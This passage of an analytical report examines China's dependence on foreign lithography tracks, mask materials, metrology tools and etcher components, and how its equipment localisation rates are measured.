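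The track bakes the wafer to dry the resist, sends it to the scanner, and bakes it again afterwards. The acid spreads during the second bake. If a resist's lines change by 2 nm for each degree, and the fab can tolerate a change of 0.2 nm, every hot plate must hold its temperature to within 0.1 degrees. The wait before the second bake must also be the same for every wafer, because the acid is already moving and gases in the air can neutralise it. The track then covers the wafer with developer, rinses it and spins it dry.

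The track has to do all this at the scanner's speed, which can mean a wafer every 11 seconds. If the second bake takes 60 seconds, the track needs at least six hot plates for that step, and all six must behave identically. Kingsemi (芯源微), a toolmaker in Shenyang, is the main Chinese company trying to build such machines. According to its annual report, *2025年年度报告*, a track contains tens of thousands of different parts and more than a hundred working units, and a wafer can travel over 100 metres inside it.

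According to the report, coating tracks also have to keep up with faster scanners. ASML's older KrF scanner handles about 250 wafers an hour, its current one handles 330, and the next will handle 400. A track limited to 300 wafers an hour would leave a quarter of the next scanner's capacity unused.

### Tokyo Electron's lead and Kingsemi's progress

Tokyo Electron had 91% of the world market for coater-developers in 2025, according to ENVALITH, a research firm that covers Japanese companies. The second supplier, Screen, is also Japanese. MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor Processing Equipment Market Growth 2025-2031* lists Kingsemi, South Korea's SEMES and a few others among the smaller makers. Japan could therefore cut off nearly the whole supply without help from any other government, which it can't do with lenses or lasers.

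These figures also put a rough ceiling on Kingsemi's share. If Screen is ahead of Kingsemi, Kingsemi has at most half of the 9% that Tokyo Electron leaves. Suppose China buys 39% of the world's tracks, the same as its share of the five big toolmakers' revenue in 2024, and Kingsemi sells all its tracks there. Its share of the Chinese market is then at most

4.5% / 39% ≈ 12%

The true figure is probably lower. 芯源微 itself calls tracks one of the few "chokepoint" fields in which the Chinese share is still low.

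Kingsemi sells four kinds of track for chip fabs. The simplest are offline models, which coat wafers without being connected to a scanner, and the others work with i-line, KrF and ArF immersion scanners. The company's annual report says that the offline, i-line and KrF machines have produced good data in volume production at several customers. The report doesn't include the immersion track in that statement, though it lists the machine as a product and mentions an industry award for it. It also says that Kingsemi's high-end tracks run in production with the world's main scanners, but doesn't specify which kind of scanner. Most likely, a fab is testing an immersion track or using one on undemanding layers, since Kingsemi would have had good reason to tell its shareholders if a fab had approved one for critical layers at 28 nm.

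Immersion adds several tasks. The track must clean the wafer's edge and back, since the scanner's water can carry particles from the edge onto the pattern, and it has to rinse off stray droplets before the second bake. Testing is also expensive. A fab can qualify a track only by connecting it to a scanner, and an immersion scanner taken out of production for a day could have exposed up to

330 × 24 ≈ 7,900 wafers

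Chinese fabs can't easily spare that capacity when export controls limit how many scanners they can buy. Aishengna's scanners might help, because they will need months of test wafers anyway. But testing an unproven track with an unproven scanner makes it much harder to tell which one caused a fault.

Two other Chinese suppliers are catching up with Kingsemi. In September 2026 Hefei Kaiyue delivered a track designed for all lithography types up to ArF immersion to a large Chinese memory maker, according to ChinaTechNews' *Hefei Kaiyue Deploys Flagship 12-Inch Coater-Developer to Advance Lithography Self-Reliance* (2026). The machine has up to 24 coating chambers and 80 heating and cooling units, and can process up to 300 wafers an hour, but the customer still has to qualify it. ACM Research, an American-listed company that does most of its business in China, has a KrF track under evaluation.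 Its chief executive expected a customer to approve the machine for production by the end of the year, according to Statementdog's transcript of the company's earnings call, *ACM Research, Inc. (ACMR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

A lack of money may hold Kingsemi back. Quartr's *KINGSEMI (688037) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports a profit of 8 million yuan for the first half of 2026, including 53 million from one-off items such as government grants. Without those items, the company would have lost about 45 million yuan. It spent 255 million yuan ($36 million) on research in 2025, while Tokyo Electron planned to spend 250 billion yen (about $1.6 billion) in its 2026 financial year, according to the trade newspaper 中国电子报. Tokyo Electron's budget covers many other machines, but even a tenth of it would be more than four times Kingsemi's research spending.

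Kingsemi gained a richer parent in June 2025, when Naura, China's largest chip toolmaker, took control, and Huawei sends its own engineers to Naura, TrendForce reports. That month, Tokyo Electron's head, Toshiki Kawai, said in Bloomberg's *Tokyo Electron Shrugs Off Fears of Chinese Rivals Catching Up* (2025) that his company's lead was growing, partly because it works closely with contract chipmakers. He had investors to reassure, but the record of Chinese tracks in immersion lithography does not yet contradict his claim.

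A Japanese cut-off could also affect Chinese-made tracks, because Kingsemi still imports some key parts. Tracks already in Chinese fabs would keep running for as long as the fabs could maintain them.

China will need to deal with tracks for EUV later. Tokyo Electron had 100% of the EUV track market in 2021, according to Patel, who also describes a dry resist from Lam Research that needs no spin coating. Lam is American, so its process would not help China get around export controls. But the Tokyo Electron model used with EUV scanners, the Lithius Pro Z, belongs to a family with more than 3,000 machines in use worldwide, and Chinese fabs may be able to adapt some of theirs for EUV.

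### Mask blanks and the Korean purchase

A photomask starts as a blank, which Global Info Research's *Global Blank Mask (Photomask Substrates) Market 2026* describes as a polished, very pure plate with a light-blocking film and a layer of resist. The standard plate is quartz glass, 152 mm square and about 6 mm thick. The best-known suppliers, Hoya, Shin-Etsu Chemical and AGC, are all Japanese.

China's most important step towards making its own mask blanks was buying a foreign maker. Fusion New Material, a Changzhou company that mainly makes silver paste for solar cells, acquired the blank business of South Korea's SK Enpulse for about 298 million yuan ($43 million), according to *聚和材料SKE收购落地 掩膜光伏双引擎全速增长* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. That was a small price for entering a market where Japanese companies have 83% of world sales of ArF blanks and Chinese companies have almost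 none, according to broker figures cited by 中财网.

In June 2026 Fusion said that its blanks had passed volume-production tests at the Korean memory maker SK hynix and several mask makers, some of them Chinese, and were on sale (金融界, *聚和材料：空白掩膜版产品已通过SK海力士等国内外半导体客户的量产验证 并实现量产销售*, 2026). Yet in November, 中财网 reported that Fusion was still sending samples of its 28 nm ArF blanks to core customers, with its 45 nm, 55 nm and KrF blanks also under way. The June approvals were therefore probably for less demanding products or for only a few customers. The broker expects more approvals between the end of 2026 and 2027.

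Capacity is modest too. A 28 nm chip needs about 50 masks and a 14 nm chip about 60. The Korean factory can make 10,000 blanks a year, enough for

10,000 / 60 ≈ 170

complete sets if the mask makers spoil none. Fusion plans another 40,000 a year in Shanghai, starting in the second half of 2027, though a later report on the same site gives 20,000. The lower number may be the first phase. Until then, Fusion's Chinese customers depend on South Korea allowing the exports, whoever owns the factory. The company has also warned investors that the business was losing money when it took over and that expansion in China will take a long time, 第一财经's *聚和材料：SKE旗下空白掩模版业务短期内不会对公司业绩产生较大影响* (2026) reports.

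A fund belonging to the third phase of China's state "Big Fund" for chips has taken a 25% stake in Nantong Crystal, an upstream supplier that makes synthetic quartz for mask plates, according to DQ India's *China’s Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company*.

Japan has less leverage than its 83% share suggests. One set of masks can print many thousands of wafers, so a ban on blanks would mainly block masks for new chip designs and replacements for damaged masks. Blanks are also easy to store. A hundred new designs with 60 masks each would take 6,000 blanks, which would fit in a small room. The resist on them ages, but a mask maker can strip it and apply a fresh coat.

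EUV blanks are far harder to make because they carry a mirror of many thin layers, and a bump buried in those layers can ruin the pattern. Digital Today reports that Japanese companies, led by Hoya, hold more than 90% of the market, and that Samsung has been evaluating blanks from the Korean company SNS Tech. China can do without EUV blanks until it has EUV scanners in production.

### Writing, protecting and inspecting the mask

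A mask writer draws the circuit in the blank's resist with an electron beam. Thanks to the scanner's fourfold reduction, a 40 nm line is 160 nm wide on the mask, but the machine has to fill a field of 104 by 132 mm. The conventional type builds the pattern from tiny rectangles, one at a time. If a mask has 100 billion of them and each takes 0.3 microseconds, writing takes

100 billion × 0.3 µs = 30,000 s ≈ 8.3 hours

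NuFlare and JEOL in Japan make most of the advanced mask writers that use a single electron beam. Austria's IMS Nanofabrication pioneered a machine that writes with about 260,000 beams at once, and NuFlare now makes multi-beam writers too. Many EUV masks need multi-beam writers, but most immersion masks don't. In China, Circuit Fabology of Hefei sells laser writers for masks at about 90 nm and coarser, and there is little sign of a Chinese electron-beam writer in commercial mask production.

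China needs very few of these machines, though. A mask writer that takes ten hours per mask and runs 80% of the time produces about 700 masks a year, enough for nearly 12 new chip designs at 60 masks each. Ten writers could supply more than a hundred designs a year. The existing machines can therefore meet much of the country's need, provided that someone can repair them.

SMIC has its own mask shop, and its 7 nm chips show that China can already obtain masks of that quality using foreign tools. Independent Chinese mask makers are further behind. Luwei supplies masks for 90 nm and coarser chips and has validated 40 and 28 nm ones, according to a post in the forum *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. But according to a broker's account on 中财网, Luwei and its rival Qingyi are still validating their 28 nm masks.

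The finished mask gets a pellicle, a thin transparent film stretched over a frame a few millimetres above the pattern. Dust lands on the film instead of the mask, where the scanner can't focus on it. Distances along the beam shrink by roughly the square of the fourfold reduction, so the image of a speck 5 mm from the pattern is out of focus by

5 mm / 4² ≈ 0.3 mm

A pellicle is a thin, transparent film mounted over a mask to keep dust off it. A speck that lands on the pellicle only dims the light slightly, because the scanner's depth of focus is around a ten-thousandth of a millimetre and the speck is far out of focus. The main makers are Mitsui Chemicals and Shin-Etsu in Japan. Laser light gradually damages pellicles, so fabs need replacements, but pellicles are small enough to stock. Chinese companies make them for older wavelengths, and there is no good evidence that any fab uses a Chinese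 one for critical immersion layers.

Mask inspection matters more for AI chips than for most others. A large AI processor can fill most of the scanner's field, so one serious mask defect may spoil every chip on every wafer. If ten memory chips share the field, the same defect spoils only a tenth of them. KLA leads in inspecting masks for immersion lithography, and Lasertec of Japan has a near-monopoly on inspecting EUV masks, according to The Machine Behind AI. Lasertec's EUV machines use 13.5 nm light because defects inside the mask's mirror layers can be invisible at longer wavelengths. Chinese mask inspection tools are mostly for mature chips.

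### Measuring the wafer

After developing a layer, the fab measures some of the wafers. If the lines are too wide or misplaced, it can strip the resist and print the layer again. Once it has etched the faulty pattern, it has to throw the wafer away.

Chipmakers measure line width with a special electron microscope, the CD-SEM ("CD" stands for critical dimension). Its beam scans across a line, and the edges appear bright because they give off more electrons than the flat surfaces. The distance between the two bright edges is the line's width. If a 20 nm line may vary by 2 nm and the measurement error should be at most a tenth of that, the microscope has to be accurate to 0.2 nm, less than the spacing between silicon atoms. Japan's Hitachi High-Tech probably has well over half of the CD-SEM market, and its main rival is Applied Materials.

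Other machines check overlay, which is how well two layers line up, by comparing marks in each layer. Others measure film thickness or search for defects. KLA receives more than half of all spending on inspection and measurement, and ASML sells overlay tools. Multiple patterning means SMIC has to take more measurements, since a layer that takes five masks requires at least four overlay checks that a single EUV exposure would avoid.

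Chinese suppliers of measurement tools include RSIC and DJEL, both listed by MarketPublishers, and Skyverse in Shenzhen. Their better tools are for chips at about 28 nm, and their combined share of the Chinese market is probably below 10%. China is likely to catch up first in measuring film thickness and last in the fastest defect inspection, where a machine has to find flaws a few tens of nanometres across on a 300 mm wafer within minutes.

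The United States already requires licences for KLA and Applied Materials to supply China's restricted advanced fabs. Hitachi is the only other established CD-SEM maker and is outside direct American control, so Japan's decision would largely determine whether those fabs could buy new CD-SEMs. A fab that lost access could still make chips using the microscopes it already had, but as it expanded it would have to measure a smaller share of its wafers and would discover faults later. A scanner running at 200 wafers an hour produces 200 suspect wafers if the fab notices an error after one hour, and 1,600 if it notices after an eight-hour shift.

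### Ranking by the chokepoint test

The ranking gives most weight to how soon a cut-off would limit chip production and whether one government could impose it. EUV items come last because China has no EUV production to interrupt, although they would be the hardest to replace. The shares for mask writers, pellicles and measurement tools are rough estimates, and so are the generations given for Chinese measurement tools.

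| Rank | Item | Foreign suppliers | Chinese alternative and finest generation qualified | Who can withhold it | When it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immersion tracks | Tokyo Electron (91% of all tracks), Screen | Kingsemi, Kaiyue; KrF in production, no confirmed immersion generation | Japan alone | Now, for every added scanner |
| 2 | Wafer measurement and inspection | KLA (over half), Hitachi High-Tech (most CD-SEMs), Applied Materials, ASML | Skyverse, RSIC, DJEL; about 28 nm for some tools | US; Japan for CD-SEMs in restricted fabs | Now, through lower yield |
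| 3 | Immersion mask inspection | KLA (most) | A few tools for mature chips | US, largely alone | Now, mainly for new designs |
| 4 | Electron-beam mask writers | NuFlare, JEOL, IMS (nearly all advanced machines) | None in commercial use; laser writers to about 90 nm | Japan and Austria together | When existing writers fail |
| 5 | ArF mask blanks | Hoya, Shin-Etsu and other Japanese makers (83%) | Fusion; 28 nm samples under test | Japan and South Korea together | After stocks run out, for new designs |
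| 6 | ArF pellicles | Mitsui Chemicals, Shin-Etsu (most) | Older wavelengths only | Mostly Japan | After stocks run out |
| 7 | EUV tracks, blanks and mask inspection | Tokyo Electron, Hoya, AGC, Lasertec (over 90% in each) | None in production | Japan, largely alone | Only once China has EUV |

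## Measuring foreign parts inside Chinese etching and deposition tools

Chinese toolmakers have done far better with the machines that etch the printed pattern and deposit new films than with scanners. CSET found that in 2024 they had 7% of the world market for deposition tools and 11% of the market for dry etchers, up from about 2% in 2019. Dry etchers use plasma, a gas of ions and electrons, instead of a liquid. But many parts of a Chinese etcher come from Japan, the United States or Europe, so a fab full of Chinese machines can still depend heavily on foreign suppliers.

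### Why fabs without EUV need more etching

A fab needs two film depositions and about seven rounds of etching or stripping to quarter the line spacing of a printed pattern, as SMIC does for the finest wires in the Kirin 9030. Cutting the lines to length takes further steps. A layer printed with a single EUV exposure needs only one or two rounds of etching.

The deposition machine also takes over some of the scanner's job, because the thickness of the second film sets the width of the finished lines. At the Kirin's pitch of 32.5 nm, the film has to be about 16 nm thick. If its thickness varies by 3%, so does the width of the lines:

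16 nm × 3% ≈ 0.5 nm

Fabs usually make such films by atomic layer deposition (ALD), which lets in two gases alternately and adds roughly 0.1 nm per cycle, so a 16 nm film takes about 160 cycles. Chinese deposition companies are weakest in ALD. By CSET's figures, they had less than 1% of the world market for ALD machines in 2024, compared with 7% for chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react on the wafer, and 10% for machines that coat wafers by knocking atoms off a solid target. ASM, one of the leading ALD companies, is Dutch.

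TrendForce reports that Gerald Yin, chairman of AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker specialising in etchers, has said fabs can reach 5 nm without EUV through multiple patterning. Yin sells the machines that this method requires, but the stockbroking analysts Zhou and Li (2026, *半导体设备2025年报&2026年一季报总结*) also expect spending on etching and deposition to rise. They write that the equipment for a given output costs several times as much at 5 nm as at 28 nm.

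### Inside a plasma etcher

An etcher starts by letting a carefully measured mixture of gases into a vacuum chamber. A mass flow controller measures each gas and adjusts a small valve to keep the flow steady, while other valves turn the gas on and off. None of them may shed particles, because these could land on the wafer. ALD machines are especially hard on valves. If a chamber coats ten wafers an hour at 160 cycles each, the valve for one of the two gases opens

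160 × 10 × 8,760 hours ≈ 14 million times a year

Two Japanese companies are particularly strong in these parts, Fujikin in valves and Horiba in flow controllers. Horiba's main flow controller factory is in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, according to an interview published by the industry association SEMI.

A radio-frequency (RF) power supply then turns the gas into plasma. Chip tools mostly use frequencies between 2 and 60 MHz, according to Zhu and Zhang (2024), in *半导体射频电源专题*. Many etchers combine two frequencies, a higher one to control how dense the plasma is and a lower one to control how hard the ions hit the wafer. The plasma's electrical resistance changes constantly, and when it doesn't match the resistance the supply expects, some of the power bounces back. If a supply designed for 50 ohms meets a plasma of 150 ohms, the share it loses is

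((150 − 50) / (150 + 50))² = 25%

A matching network between the two corrects this, and in the most advanced processes it has to do so within microseconds.

The wafer lies on an electrostatic chuck, a ceramic plate that holds it in place with electric charge. Helium flows between the wafer and the chuck to carry heat away. At a typical pressure of 2.7 kilopascals, the helium pushes a 300 mm wafer upwards with a force of about 190 newtons, the weight of a 19 kg object. The chuck has to resist that force and keep the wafer at an even temperature, because etching speed depends on temperature.

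The plasma also attacks the chamber. Toolmakers line it with ceramics and surround the wafer with a ring of silicon or silicon carbide, which wears away and has to be replaced regularly. The rubber seals that keep air out must withstand the same gases, so toolmakers use expensive fluorine-based rubber where the plasma is strongest.

Pumps remove the used gas. Half a litre of gas a minute sounds like very little, but at a chamber pressure of 2 pascals it expands about 50,000 times, so the pump has to remove

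0.5 litres × 50,000 / 60 seconds ≈ 420 litres a second

A control valve above the pump opens and closes slightly to keep the pressure steady, and a gate valve seals the chamber while the machine works. The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor equipment* puts the Swiss company VAT's share of vacuum valves for chip tools at 75%. A robot moves wafers in and out of the chamber. At 100 wafers an hour, it makes at least 1.75 million transfers a year without scratching a wafer or releasing dust.

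The table lists some of the leading makers and their Chinese competitors. Several of these companies make more than one of the parts.

| Part | Leading foreign makers | Chinese competitors | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas valves | Fujikin (Japan), Swagelok (US) | Kinglai | Millions of openings without leaks or particles |
| Mass flow controllers | Horiba, Fujikin (Japan), MKS (US) | Sevenstar Flow, owned by Naura | Accuracy at very small flows |
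| RF power supplies | MKS, Advanced Energy (US), Daihen (Japan) | Hengyunchang, Yingjie Electric | Fast matching and several frequencies at once |
| Electrostatic chucks | Shinko Electric, NGK, Kyocera (Japan) | Naura, U-Precision, Kematek | Even temperature across the wafer |
| Ceramic parts | Kyocera, NGK (Japan), CoorsTek (US) | Kematek | Purity and resistance to plasma |
| Vacuum pumps | Ebara (Japan), Edwards (UK) | Hanbell, SKY | Years of pumping corrosive gas |
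| Gate and control valves | VAT (Switzerland) | Kinglai | Sealing without shedding particles |
| Seals | DuPont, Greene Tweed (US), Valqua (Japan) | Xinmi | Long life in plasma |
| Wafer-handling robots | Brooks (US), Rorze, Yaskawa (Japan) | Siasun | Clean, exact movement in a vacuum |

China has at least one maker of every part in the table. Index.vn, a Vietnamese site summarising a Nikkei analysis, says the same of nearly every tool, material and component in chipmaking, but adds that the Chinese versions don't yet match foreign ones in durability, reliability or performance.

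Some parts are much easier to replace than others. *半导体零部件国产化程度低，蕴含巨大投资机会* (2024), a Chinese broker's report, distinguishes parts that a toolmaker designs itself from standard parts it buys ready-made. A toolmaker can send its own drawings for a chamber or frame to a local machine shop. A standard valve or power supply has to work in many companies' machines and needs approval from both toolmakers and fabs, which takes years. Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war* (2021) reported that the memory maker YMTC spent two years tracing its suppliers, down to the screws, and found that precision bearings, good vacuum chambers, motors and RF components still came from abroad.

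No single country makes all the important parts. SEMI's *Critical subsystems mapping out risks posed by growing trade war* describes each region as having its own strengths and weaknesses. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), congressional testimony by a former US official, says that Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems and that machines can often take competing companies' parts. If a Chinese toolmaker replaces an MKS power supply with one from Japan's Daihen, it no longer needs the American part but still depends just as much on foreign parts.

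### Hengyunchang's power supplies

Public data are better for RF power supplies than for most other parts, because the leading Chinese maker, Hengyunchang of Shenzhen, published detailed accounts to list its shares. Its draft prospectus, *招股说明书* (2025), cites an estimate by the market researcher Frost & Sullivan that Chinese companies supplied under 7% of the RF power systems in China's chip industry in 2023. The share was still under 12% in 2024, according to a broker's note, *恒运昌（688785.SH）新股覆盖研究* (Li, 2026).

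Hengyunchang began developing power supplies with Piotech, a Chinese maker of deposition machines, in 2018 and received its first volume orders, for one type of machine, in 2020. The company says that its second generation is good enough for 28 nm chips and its third for 14 nm, and that both are in volume production. It also says that the third generation matches the second-newest products from MKS and Advanced Energy. Li says that Chinese suppliers in general still lag in high-speed matching, in supplies with several frequencies and in the specially shaped voltages that advanced etching needs. This gap matters a good deal for AI chips because multiple patterning depends on advanced etching.

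Hengyunchang's parts also go into foreign machines. SMIC can't get spares or repairs from some American suppliers, so in 2021 Hengyunchang replaced the RF power supply in one of SMIC's imported etchers. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, has developed electrostatic chucks to replace worn ones in Lam Research machines, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). A new Chinese part can therefore reduce dependence in machines already installed as well as in new Chinese ones.

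A Chinese power supply can contain foreign parts. Hengyunchang has switched to Chinese capacitors, power transistors and some of its programmable chips since 2021, but it says in its prospectus that it still buys some components abroad and warns that trade restrictions could disrupt their supply.

Hengyunchang's recent sales suggest that progress has slowed. In 2024 it sold RF systems worth 426 million yuan, about 6.5% of the Chinese chip industry's 6.56 billion yuan market for them. In January 2026, Li reported that management expected total sales of 489 to 515 million yuan for 2025, a fall of 5–10%. If RF systems made up 77% of that, as they did in the first half of the year, they brought in 374 to 395 million yuan. Li's growth figures imply a market of about 7.5 billion yuan, so Hengyunchang's share probably fell to around 5%. Other Chinese suppliers may have gained share, or toolmakers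 may have been using up stocks from 2024.

Such percentages also depend on how analysts define the market. Zhu and Zhang value China's 2022 market for chip-industry RF power supplies, including Taiwan, at $96.6 million (about 650 million yuan). Frost & Sullivan's figures imply about 5.3 billion yuan that year for mainland China alone. Hengyunchang's 2022 RF sales of 99 million yuan would be 15% of the smaller market but less than 2% of the larger one. The two sources must be counting different products, so percentages based on their figures aren't comparable.

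### Growth at Naura, AMEC and Piotech

Sales of finished Chinese machines have grown much more steadily. According to Index.vn, Naura's revenue rose from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion in the first nine months of 2025. AMEC's revenue grew more than fivefold between 2020 and 2025, and Piotech's about thirteenfold. CSET found that Piotech gained nearly all of its 4% share of the world market for chemical vapour deposition tools within two years.

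Some of Naura's growth comes from solar and battery equipment, which brought in about 18% of its revenue, according to industry sources cited in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* by the Washington think tank CSIS. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) ranks Naura fifth in the world by 2025 sales, behind ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. That ranking seems to leave out KLA, whose annual revenue of about $12 billion is more than double Naura's.

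AMEC had developed 54 types of machine by August 2026 and aims for more than 100 within five years, partly by buying other companies, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). It invested 3.74 billion yuan in research and development in 2025, 30% of its revenue, TrendForce reports. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan*, count about 190 types in the main stage of chipmaking. AMEC could cover half of them and still have a small share of each market, because covering a type only means having a product to sell.

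Competition is cutting into profit margins. AMEC's revenue rose 36.6% in 2025, but its gross margin fell by 1.9 percentage points to 39.2%. Naura's gross margin fell by 2.8 points to 41.4% in the first nine months of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Ye and colleagues complain that almost every field with Chinese products now has more than five Chinese competitors, many of them copying one another instead of replacing imports. AMEC's chairman predicted in October 2026 that the industry would consolidate (DIGITIMES, 2026).

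### How to read a localisation rate

A localisation rate is the share of machines, spending, process steps or parts that Chinese suppliers account for, and the result can vary widely depending on which is measured. Suppose a fab orders 100 machines for a new production line. Fifty are Chinese and cost $3 million each, and fifty are foreign and cost $7 million each. The Chinese machines perform 400 of the 1,000 process steps. The localisation rate is then 50% by number of machines, 30% by spending and 40% by process steps.

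Every machine contains 20 critical parts, such as power supplies and flow controllers. (*Semiconductor Critical Subsystems and Components Market*, by the research firm TechInsights, defines "critical subsystems" as technology that directly affects the wafer during processing.) Each Chinese machine has five Chinese critical parts and 15 foreign ones. The foreign machines have no Chinese critical parts.

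| What is counted | Chinese | Total | Localisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Process steps | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Money | $150 million | $500 million | 30% |
| Critical parts | 250 | 2,000 | 12.5% |
| Machines without foreign critical parts | 0 | 100 | 0% |

This fab could truthfully report that half its new machines are Chinese, even though three-quarters of the critical parts inside them are foreign. An embargo on those parts could stop production of the machines, as with SMEE's scanners.

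The toolmaker could report an even higher rate. Say it spends $1.5 million on the parts of each machine, of which $700,000 goes on Chinese frames, chambers, pipes and cables. The 20 critical parts cost $40,000 each, so the five Chinese ones add $200,000:

($700,000 + $200,000) / $1,500,000 = 60%

A rate can also cover only new production lines or all of them. If the fab already has 1,000 machines, 15% of them Chinese, the new line raises its overall rate to just

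(150 + 50) / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 18%

A company's nationality can also be unclear. CSET counts Mattson Technology as Chinese because a Beijing state company owns it, although it is based in the United States. Mattson is the main reason China ties with Japan for first place in machines that strip resist with plasma, at 35% of the market each. A part bought in China may also come from a local factory owned by a Japanese company such as Ferrotec. Whether that part counts as domestic depends on the purpose of the measurement. The local factory helps if a foreign government blocks shipments, but much less if that government also orders the parent company to stop production or withhold materials.

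### Estimates from 2020 to 2025

According to the House Select Committee, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, which is near the upper end of the estimates for 2023. CSIS calculated 9.6% for that year but noted that the research firm Bernstein had 15%. Bernstein's *China Semicap* (Lin and Rasgon, 2026) put the share at 16% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, while Zhou and Li (2026) estimated 20% and 22%. The China Semiconductor Industry Association has the highest figures, 25% for 2024 and 35% for 2025, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026).

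Bernstein's and the association's figures fit similar growth but start at different levels. If Chinese toolmakers' sales grew by a third in 2025 while the total market stayed flat, Bernstein's 16% would become 21%, and the association's 25% would become 33%. AMEC's revenue grew at about that pace. The starting levels probably differ because Bernstein and the association define the market or Chinese equipment differently.

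Import data offer a check on that level. China imported chipmaking equipment worth $47.07 billion in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). Ye and colleagues put Chinese toolmakers' sales that year at 85.3 billion yuan, or about $11.8 billion:

$11.8 billion / ($11.8 billion + $47.1 billion) ≈ 20%

The imports include machines for foreign-owned fabs in China, which makes the result too low as a measure of Chinese fabs' purchases. Exports and any solar equipment counted in the Chinese sales would make it too high. Still, about a fifth in 2024 and a quarter in 2025 looks more plausible than the association's 35%.

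The share is higher for etchers. If Chinese toolmakers sell nearly all their dry etchers at home, and China buys 39% of the world's, as assumed earlier for tracks, their 11% of the world market equals

11% / 39% ≈ 28%

of the Chinese one. For deposition tools, the same calculation gives 18%. AMEC alone had about 5% of the world market for dry etchers, or 13% of the Chinese one, close to the 15% that TrendForce reports for it.

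All these figures count a Chinese machine as wholly Chinese, whoever made its valves. To estimate how much of the money stays with Chinese companies, suppose that parts make up half of a machine's price and 40% of them by value are foreign. Then 20% of the price goes abroad, and a home share of 25% shrinks to

25% × (1 − 0.20) = 20%

### The 50% requirement

Chinese officials have set localisation targets for years. A 2015 government roadmap, cited by CSIS, called for 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm chips to be Chinese by 2025. In 2021 a Chinese chip executive told Nikkei Asia that everyone in the industry knew of an unwritten rule that at least 30% of the tools in a new plant had to be local.

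The current 50% requirement is also unpublished. Three people familiar with it told Reuters that companies seeking approval to build or expand a fab must show through their purchasing tenders that at least half the equipment will be Chinese-made. Officials typically reject applications that fall short but allow exceptions when supplies are limited. The threshold may keep rising. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) cites a target of around 70% for mature processes by 2027. One of Reuters' sources said officials eventually want 100%.

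The reported rule doesn't specify whether "half the equipment" means half the machines or half the spending, and it doesn't address the parts inside. Fabs need many fairly cheap cleaning and stripping machines, in which China is already about 50% self-sufficient by analysts' estimates. The target would therefore be much easier to reach if it were measured by number of machines rather than by spending. A Chinese etcher with a Japanese valve presumably counts as domestic, because otherwise few machines would qualify.

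Officials also relax the requirement for advanced production lines, where Chinese equipment isn't fully available. A fab could therefore meet the 50% rule for its older products while its 7 nm line, the kind used to make AI chips, still relied mostly on foreign equipment. Even so, the rule seems to have helped Naura. The company recently got its etchers working on a 14 nm line and is now testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line, two people told Reuters. One of them said the requirement had sped this up.

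The rule's effect is hard to separate from that of export controls. Those controls had already forced SMIC to work with Chinese toolmakers, a former Naura employee told Reuters. The journal American Affairs predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will probably be able to run with 50% Chinese tools even without government support. If so, the rule mostly speeds up a change that was already under way. In October 2026 the chipmaker Hua Hong signed agreements with four Chinese toolmakers to adopt their machines faster, according to DIGITIMES.

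### Checking AMEC's claim of 60%

AMEC says it buys 60% of the parts for its etchers in China, and 80% of the parts for its machines that deposit the crystal layers of LEDs and similar devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to achieve 'basic' self-sufficiency for chip fab tools this summer*. AMEC's chairman, Gerald Yin, also expected China's chip equipment supply chain to reach basic self-sufficiency in the summer of 2024, but acknowledged problems with quality and reliability.

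The 60% figure is believable if it refers to value or to the number of parts. The example above shows how a toolmaker can reach it even when most of its critical parts are foreign. It would be harder to believe that Chinese companies make 60% of the critical parts in AMEC's most advanced etchers. In 2024, Chinese products made up less than one-eighth of China's RF power supplies by value.

Company accounts also suggest that 60% is too high for the industry as a whole. If parts make up half of a machine's price, and all Chinese toolmakers bought 60% of theirs from Chinese suppliers, those purchases in 2024 came to

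85.3 billion yuan × 50% × 60% ≈ 26 billion yuan

Five of the best-known Chinese suppliers (Fortune Precision, Yingjie Electric, Sprint Precision, Kematek and Hengyunchang) had a combined revenue of 7.4 billion yuan that year, including exports and sales to other industries. Much of the 26 billion yuan difference could come from hundreds of smaller suppliers or from parts that Naura makes for itself, but that is a large amount to come from outside these five companies.

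Whether Chinese parts makers seem to be growing more slowly than Chinese toolmakers depends on which parts makers are counted. In 2024 the revenue of 14 toolmakers rose 33%, while that of four parts makers rose 9%, according to Zhou and Li (2025), in *半导体设备&零部件行业2024年报&2025一季报总结*. In the first quarter of 2025 the toolmakers grew 37% and the parts makers shrank 6%. But two of the four parts makers, Yingjie and Hanbell, also sell a great deal to other industries, and Yingjie's revenue barely grew in 2024. Li's figures for companies more focused on chip equipment show much faster growth that year, at 47% for Fortune Precision, 78% for Kematek and 104% for Sprint Precision.

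So Chinese parts gained ground in 2024, but 2025 looks weaker. Fortune Precision's chip-related sales rose only 11% in 2025, and its gross margin on them fell by nearly five percentage points to 24%. Together with the fall at Hengyunchang, this suggests that toolmakers either bought too many parts in 2024 or turned more to foreign suppliers. They could still buy abroad. Kevin Kurland, a former US Commerce Department official, says in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* that Europe and Japan can replace many of the American parts that blacklisted Chinese toolmakers can't buy.

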